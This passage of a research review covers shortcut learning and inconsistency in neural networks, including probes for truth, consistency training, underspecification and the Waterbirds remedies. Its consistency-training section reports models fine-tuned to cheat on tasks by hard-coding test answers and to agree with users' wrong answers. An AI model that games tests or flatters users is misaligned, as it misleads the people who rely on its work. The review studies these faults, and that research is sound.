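averaged over all questions. The first term is the negation constraint. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises indecision. Two answers of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while answers of 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to answer wrongly. But a probe that reverses every answer has the same loss, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

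Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a deeper objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Let h be 1 if a question has some property, such as containing the word "banana", and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version has a loss of exactly 0. Every yes-or-no property therefore satisfies the constraint, not only truth, just as several readings satisfied the four sums.

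The proof doesn't show that this happens in practice, because a linear probe can use only what the model's activity encodes in a suitable form. To test whether it does, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and trained the probe to identify whether each review was positive. The probe tended to sort the reviews by the added word instead. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe tended to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

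The tests made these distractions deliberately prominent, so they don't overturn the earlier results on ordinary questions, where truth may have been the most prominent property. But nobody can tell from the loss whether a probe has found the truth or somebody's opinion, which is a serious limitation for a method meant for questions whose answers people don't know.

### Labels that support one another

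Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had more success with a broader kind of coherence. The method in their *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* searches for a set of labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives a candidate set the score

α · Σ log p(label i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be labelling two solutions to a maths problem as correct although their final answers differ. Counting contradictions helps to exclude lazy solutions, such as giving every example the same label. The program starts with a few random labels, then adds and changes labels, mostly keeping the changes that raise the score.

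The researchers then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels. On tests of mathematical solutions, common misconceptions and helpfulness, these models did about as well as models trained on the benchmarks' reference labels, and better than models trained on crowdsourced labels. This is strong evidence that coherence can bring out abilities a model already has, at least on those tasks.

The method can't supply a concept that the model has no tendency to favour. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. This fits the banana experiment, because both methods find whatever property best organises the model's predictions. On the three benchmarks, that property happened to be close to the one the researchers wanted.

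### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training goes further and changes the model so that its answers agree across samples, wordings or formats. Li and colleagues' logical losses for sentence inference are an early example. The method appeals to developers because it needs few or no human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested what it does to models that already have a known fault.

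They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of these, the model generates new answers, usually chooses among them or revises them, and is trained on the result. For example, one method samples three answers and keeps the one the model assigns the highest probability. The other two train the model to react to a prompt with a misleading addition as it would without it.

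One fault was a shortcut based on the word "ambiance". In the training data, restaurant reviews that contained it were always positive and those that didn't were always negative. The researchers tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. Before consistency training, the models' predictions matched the shortcut on about 40% of these reviews.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell |
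|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour after training on risky financial advice | 18% | 115 of 160 (72%) |
| Cheating on the test of a task, such as hard-coding its answers | 76% | 111 of 175 (63%) |
| Using "ambiance" as a sign of a positive review | 40% | 86 of 173 (50%) |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) | 78% | 43 of 174 (25%) |

Consistency training did not systematically remove the "ambiance" shortcut. This is unsurprising, because a model can base several answers about the same review on the word "ambiance", and those answers will be consistent with one another, leaving nothing for the training to correct. The reviews used for consistency training also seem to have come from the collection in which the word always predicted the right answer.

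Africa and Mani call the result genuine neutrality, which is a little too strong, because effects in opposite directions can also produce an even split. One of the two methods that use misleading additions reduced the shortcut by 13 points on average, while the other increased it by 9.5. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the shortcut decreased in nine of ten runs. These groups of runs are small, but they suggest that the effect depends on the method and the model.

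### When agreement helps

The researchers suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthens those that are stable. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, whereas the cheating took many forms. Labels also differed between two models about ten times as much on the cheating tasks as on the sycophancy tasks.

In a control experiment that trained the model on its own single most likely answer, with no comparison or selection, cheating fell in 70% of runs and the harmful behaviour in 80%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from further training on the model's own text rather than from making its answers agree. Sycophancy barely changed on average in the control, so selecting or revising answers probably contributed to its rise.

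The two methods that use misleading additions reduced cheating the most, by about 50 points. But models trained this way averaged 26% to 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Models trained with the other methods averaged about 52%. The paper's capability tables are hard to reconcile with one another, but if these averages are right, some models may have stopped cheating because they had lost most of their general ability.

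Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that the same two methods reduce sycophancy. (Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers.) The results probably differ because the models started out differently. Both methods train a model to respond to a misleading prompt as it does to a neutral one. If a model errs on 10% of neutral prompts and 40% of misleading ones, training that works perfectly lowers its error rate on misleading prompts to 10%. If it instead errs on 70% of neutral prompts, the same training raises its error rate on misleading prompts from 40% to 70%. Irpan and colleagues began with models that usually answered neutral prompts well, while Africa and Mani began with models that they had made sycophantic.

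Their results support this explanation. With the five methods that generate new answers, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version Meta had already trained as an assistant. Consistency training is therefore a reasonable way to spread good behaviour that a model already shows on most prompts, if someone has checked that behaviour against correct answers.

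Model size also matters, so checking a small model may not be enough. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the same five methods increased cheating in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. The researchers ran each combination only once at that size and treat the result as exploratory. They still recommend testing a model for faults both before and after consistency training, especially when its size changes.

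## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A neuro-symbolic system can satisfy every logical rule and still misread its inputs, while GPT-5.4-mini can answer a question correctly and then contradict that answer. The table compares these two cases with the other six.

| Case | Cue | Rule broken | How researchers found the fault | In use? | Newer systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Hospital, side markers, ink, a linked tumour trait | Invariance | Edited images, other hospitals, subgroups | One melanoma classifier was on sale | Pathology networks still lose accuracy within subgroups (2026) |
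| Sentence inference | Shared words, negation | Symmetry, transitivity | Pairs on which the cue misleads, swapped sentences | Research only | A small network still used cues (2025); little evidence on chat models |
| Logic puzzles | Number of rules | Nobody tested one | A second puzzle generator, balanced rule counts | Research only | Deep networks trained on proofs come close to solving them (2026) |
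| Facts in one direction | None found | Inverse relations | Invented people, parents of celebrities | Yes | Yes, though less when a model reasons first (2026) |
| Manhattan routes | Perhaps the rough direction of the destination | Same position, same legal continuations | Pairs of routes, detours | Research only | Better training helps but leaves contradictions (2025) |
| Arithmetic problems | Words such as "smaller" | Invariance | An added irrelevant sentence | Yes | Little or no loss if the sentence is clearly irrelevant (2026) |
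| Equivalent questions | Mostly unknown | Invariance, negation | Restated questions | Yes | Yes, at very different rates (2026) |
| Wrong concepts | A misreading that gives the right answers | None | Concept labels, changed rules | Research only | Common in tests from 2024 |

A "yes" under "in use" means that people could buy or query the system, whether or not anyone has traced an injury or a loss to the fault.

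### Which faults occur together

Medical images give the clearest case of a shortcut causing an inconsistency. Swapping a side marker changes the network's estimate but not the lungs, so one edit shows both faults. BERT also had both faults in sentence inference, but nobody has shown that relying on cues caused its symmetry failures. The arithmetic problems belong with these two cases if their wording was clear, because the models' errors matched what the misleading word suggested.

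The neuro-symbolic systems combine a shortcut with consistency. The system that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 4, 1 and 2 adds correctly, never contradicts itself and fails on a new pair of digits. (Some misreadings of this kind survive even when the training data are complete, so they do not need a spurious correlation.)

Three of the cases show inconsistency without an identified shortcut: facts learned in one direction, the random-route taxi network, and GPT-5.4's answers to restated questions. The way training updates a model explains the one-way facts fairly well. The taxi network sometimes loses track of the taxi's position, which explains some of its impossible routes. The lack of an identified shortcut in GPT-5.4 mostly reflects how little of the model outsiders can examine.

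The logic puzzles cannot yet be classified because Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether BERT's answers contradicted one another. BERT used the number of rules as a cue, and a model that relied only on that cue would pass one consistency check and fail another. Its classification would therefore depend on the check used.

### Many rules that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on new data from the training distribution. The standard test can't distinguish these models, so an arbitrary choice such as the random seed may determine which one an engineer gets.

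They contrast this with a structural failure, in which the best possible model for the training distribution uses the cue. Their example is the surgical ink in Winkler and colleagues' melanoma study. A doctor who marks a mole may know something that the photograph does not show, so the ink carries real information, and a classifier that ignored it would score lower on similar images. The two situations can be very close, as they are with the cows and camels. If the shape rule errs on 5% of the training pictures, it ties with the background rule and the choice is underspecified, but if it errs on 6%, the background rule is more accurate and the failure is structural.

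Training a model repeatedly can help distinguish structural failures from underspecification. A structural failure should appear in every copy, whereas underspecification should produce copies that agree on ordinary data and differ on unusual data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

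The medical evidence is more limited. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for the smaller number of images from the new camera (287, compared with 3,712 in the standard test). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied across skin types, though chance could explain most of that variation.

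For language, the researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on each of two tasks. On a task that asks which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how strongly each copy linked occupations with gender, and compared those links with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. All the copies had seen the same text, so the data alone did not determine how much they relied on the stereotype.

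The 100 copies of BERT that scored between 0% and 66% on subject-object swaps also fit this account. But McCoy and colleagues found such wide variation in only one of the six main categories of HANS. The copies scored fairly similarly in the other five, including two where the shortcut rules give wrong answers. The single BERT in the original HANS study also got most of the pairs in those two categories wrong, so failure there looks systematic and needs an explanation other than the random seed.

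### Cues that are easy to use

One such explanation, from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), is that standard training tends to find simple rules. The paper measures how simple a feature is by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that puts one class on the left and the other on the right needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

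One experiment used pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. A network could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy, so both halves of the picture were useful. But all four types of network trained on whole pictures relied on the digit. Shuffling the digits between pictures left the networks' output unrelated to the class, while shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference.

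A network may rely on a simple feature even when this makes it less accurate. In another experiment, the simple feature could classify 95% of examples correctly and each complex feature could classify 100%. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100% on new examples, but when the simple feature was present too, they relied on it and scored about 95%. They still fitted 98% to almost 100% of their training examples, presumably by memorising many of the exceptions. Training missed a better rule that was available for the same data, so this case is neither a tie between equally good rules nor a structural failure.

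These features are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that spurious cues in real data are simple. It is hard to count how many straight pieces a decision boundary would need to recognise a hospital.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that studies of simplicity can easily confuse. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. For every training example they drew two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, whose signs matched the class with chosen probabilities. They then combined the numbers into a single input of 100 values:

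x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input. The researchers could therefore vary the shortcut's strength and its predictiveness independently. In every setting, the core feature matched the class 90% of the time. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would rely partly on the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much more each network relied on it than that classifier would.

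When both features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. For example, networks relied too much on a shortcut that matched the class 85% of the time if it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks showed little bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

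Their theory for a very wide network with one hidden layer gives a rule for the trade-off. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

α·μ, where Φ(μ) is the feature's predictivity

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The weaker predictor therefore wins once it is about 1.24 times as strong in the input. A cue that is right only 60% of the time, with μ ≈ 0.25, wins once it is about five times as strong. The proof uses several approximations, and the preference first appears in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure of sensitivity, so it gives the direction of the bias and says little about its size.

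### How far these accounts reach

The pneumonia network was probably a structural failure. The hospital alone ranked the pooled images better than the network ranked images within either hospital, so ignoring the hospital would have made the network's ranking of the pooled images much worse. Availability probably contributed too, since most patches of an X-ray revealed where it came from. In sentence inference, how badly BERT failed on some pairs depended on the random seed, while its general reliance on shared words over grammar fits simplicity bias. But nobody has measured how available either cue was to BERT.

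For the logic puzzles, a correct solver would also have been the best model on the training data, so the data did not favor a flawed solver. Counting rules is easier than following a six-step proof, which would explain why BERT did well on short proofs and guessed on long ones. The four sums with handwritten digits are the purest case of underspecification, since exactly three readings of the digits fit the data perfectly.

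Text that says only "A is B" doesn't determine how a model will answer the reverse question, but that alone doesn't explain why models fail to answer it. If chance had decided the outcome, some of Berglund and colleagues' 12 training runs might have learned to answer it, but none did. The gradient explains this directly because it strengthens only the path from A to B, although simplicity also plays a part in Ma and colleagues' one-layer model.

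Neither underspecification nor simplicity bias explains why a taxi network with a mostly accurate map loses its position on long rides. The arithmetic errors would fit underspecification if the models had trained on problems in which every number mattered, since "use every number" and "use the relevant numbers" give the same answers on such problems. But the companies don't publish their training data, and outsiders can't retrain GPT-5.4 with a hundred random seeds, so these explanations remain plausible guesses for the large commercial models.

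### Remedies on the Waterbirds test

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training pictures the background matches the bird, and only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

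Models here rely on the background more than its predictivity justifies. Hermann and colleagues made their own versions of the data and found that accuracy on birds with the unusual background rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pictures, so 56 of them count for very little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise

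max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Their method (group DRO, for distributionally robust optimisation) keeps a weight for each group and raises it while the group's loss is high. This did not work well enough on its own, because a large network can fit every training picture, including the 56 rare ones, which brings the loss of every group close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve. The researchers therefore added a strong penalty on large parameters to stop the network from fitting everything. With this penalty, ordinary training no longer fit the rare pictures, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. An extra allowance for small groups raised that to 90.5%.

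Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the network in the ordinary way, then replaced only its last layer. They trained the new layer on a small set of pictures in which all four groups were equally common. The table gives each team's main results, including its own baseline.

| Team | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
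|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Sampling all groups equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Retraining the last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The two baselines differ by 11 points, so the 1.5-point gap between the best methods is not evidence that one is better. However, retraining the last layer takes much less compute and needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

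A network's last layer multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. A new last layer can change the weights but can't create new features. If replacing the last layer raises worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, the earlier layers must already have learned the information about the bird during ordinary training, and the old last layer must have given it too little weight compared with the background.

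A separate test supports the same conclusion. Kirichenko and colleagues tested their networks on pictures of birds against a plain grey background. One network scored 93.7%, up from 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures. For a network trained on data in which the background always matched the bird, the score rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

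These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and some of their ability to recognise birds may have come from there. So the researchers also trained networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves, in the style of Shah and colleagues. When the upper digit always matched the class in training, the networks got 0% of mismatched pictures right. Yet a new classifier could identify the lower half from the networks' features when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing. When it showed a car or truck, the classifier could not identify it reliably unless some training pictures had broken the correlation. A network can therefore represent a feature without using it in its answers, but a perfect and very simple cue can sometimes keep the network from learning a difficult feature well.

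Retraining the last layer may still leave some cues in use. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, where the spurious cue was a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on harmless lesions without one dropped significantly, meaning that more of them were misclassified as malignant.

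### Searching for unknown cues

All these remedies require someone to know the cue, because the groups depend on it. A tool for text classifiers tries to find the cues as well. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start by showing a large language model some training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK then works in three stages:

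- It keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
- It checks whether the trained classifier favours that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
- GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, a second model checks the edits, and UNMASK measures how far the classifier's probability for the label falls.

The last stage is an invariance check, which tests whether changing one suspected spurious cue changes the model's prediction. If it does, that is evidence of both a shortcut and an inconsistency.

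On MultiNLI, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including shared words and negation, without anyone naming them in advance. It confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, used six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This pattern multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, but neither network depended on it. A model may therefore not use a pattern even when it correlates strongly with a label in the data.

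In film reviews, the tool found words that predicted whether a review was positive, but removing them while keeping the sentiment hardly changed the classifier's output. None of the 13 patterns the tool could test counted as a shortcut, which is the right result because words of praise are part of what the task measures.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to define groups for retraining. The best method raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%, though results varied considerably between seeds. Retraining only the last layer did not help with sentence inference, and the researchers suggest this is because its weights can't separate grammatical patterns that are spread across three labels. On a test of toxic online comments, where mentions of a group's identity are a spurious cue, the same method worked best, raising BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to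 71.8%. This is close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with groups labelled by people. After ordinary training, RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS but 3.3 points worse on the toxic comments, so better pretraining can remove one shortcut and leave another.

The tool can find only cues that can be written as a true-or-false expression, which excludes many involving topic or style. Removing a pattern can also change the sentence in other ways, and UNMASK often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect of one cue may be too large. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The causal tests covered only BERT and RoBERTa, two models that are several years old. The researchers also searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted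 which answer people preferred. They did not test whether any judging model uses those cues.

Looking inside the network might reveal cues that nobody can describe in advance. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, but give an example of how it can go wrong. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors looks identical to one that responds to men, and a researcher can't tell whether the network is choosing a masculine word because of the person's job. The interpretation is underspecified in the same way as the network's rule, and only data that break the correlation can settle it.

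### When a shortcut may be acceptable

If a cue holds wherever people use a model, relying on it may do no harm, and stopping the model from relying on it can make the model worse. When the test had the same mix of backgrounds as the training data, retraining the last layer on Waterbirds about tripled the number of errors, lowering average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often unusual backgrounds occur. As a rough estimate, suppose that accuracy on both kinds of bird with an unusual background equals the worst-group figure. The retrained network would then make fewer errors overall only if more than about 22% of the pictures had an unusual background. The real threshold is probably higher, because the ordinary network should do better on the other unusual group than on the worst one. Someone who sorts photographs from a fixed camera by a lake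 might reasonably keep the ordinary network.

This defence is weaker when the errors fall on the people who most need the right answer. A network that looks for chest tubes, for example, would miss patients who have not yet been treated. The defence also fails when the cue exists only because a doctor has already made the judgement that the model is supposed to provide. D'Amour and colleagues note that surgical ink, for example, would be missing if the classifier saw the mole before a doctor did.

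Inconsistency can also be tolerable. Leela Chess Zero contradicts itself in some positions and still plays far better than any person. A chess engine is judged by the quality of its moves, and large contradictions are rare. Contradictions do more harm to a forecaster who takes bets at the quoted probabilities, because other people can exploit the contradictions.

People and animals take shortcuts too, as the horse Hans did. Geirhos and colleagues note that comparative psychology, education and linguistics describe related problems, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. It would therefore be unfair to treat every shortcut as proof that a system has learned nothing, or to expect a model to be perfectly consistent when no person is.

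People seem less prone to these faults. On HANS, people's errors did not lean towards "entailment" as the models' did, and on InvariantBench people were far more consistent than even the best models. However, researchers designed both tests to expose weaknesses in models, and a test designed around human weaknesses might favour the models.
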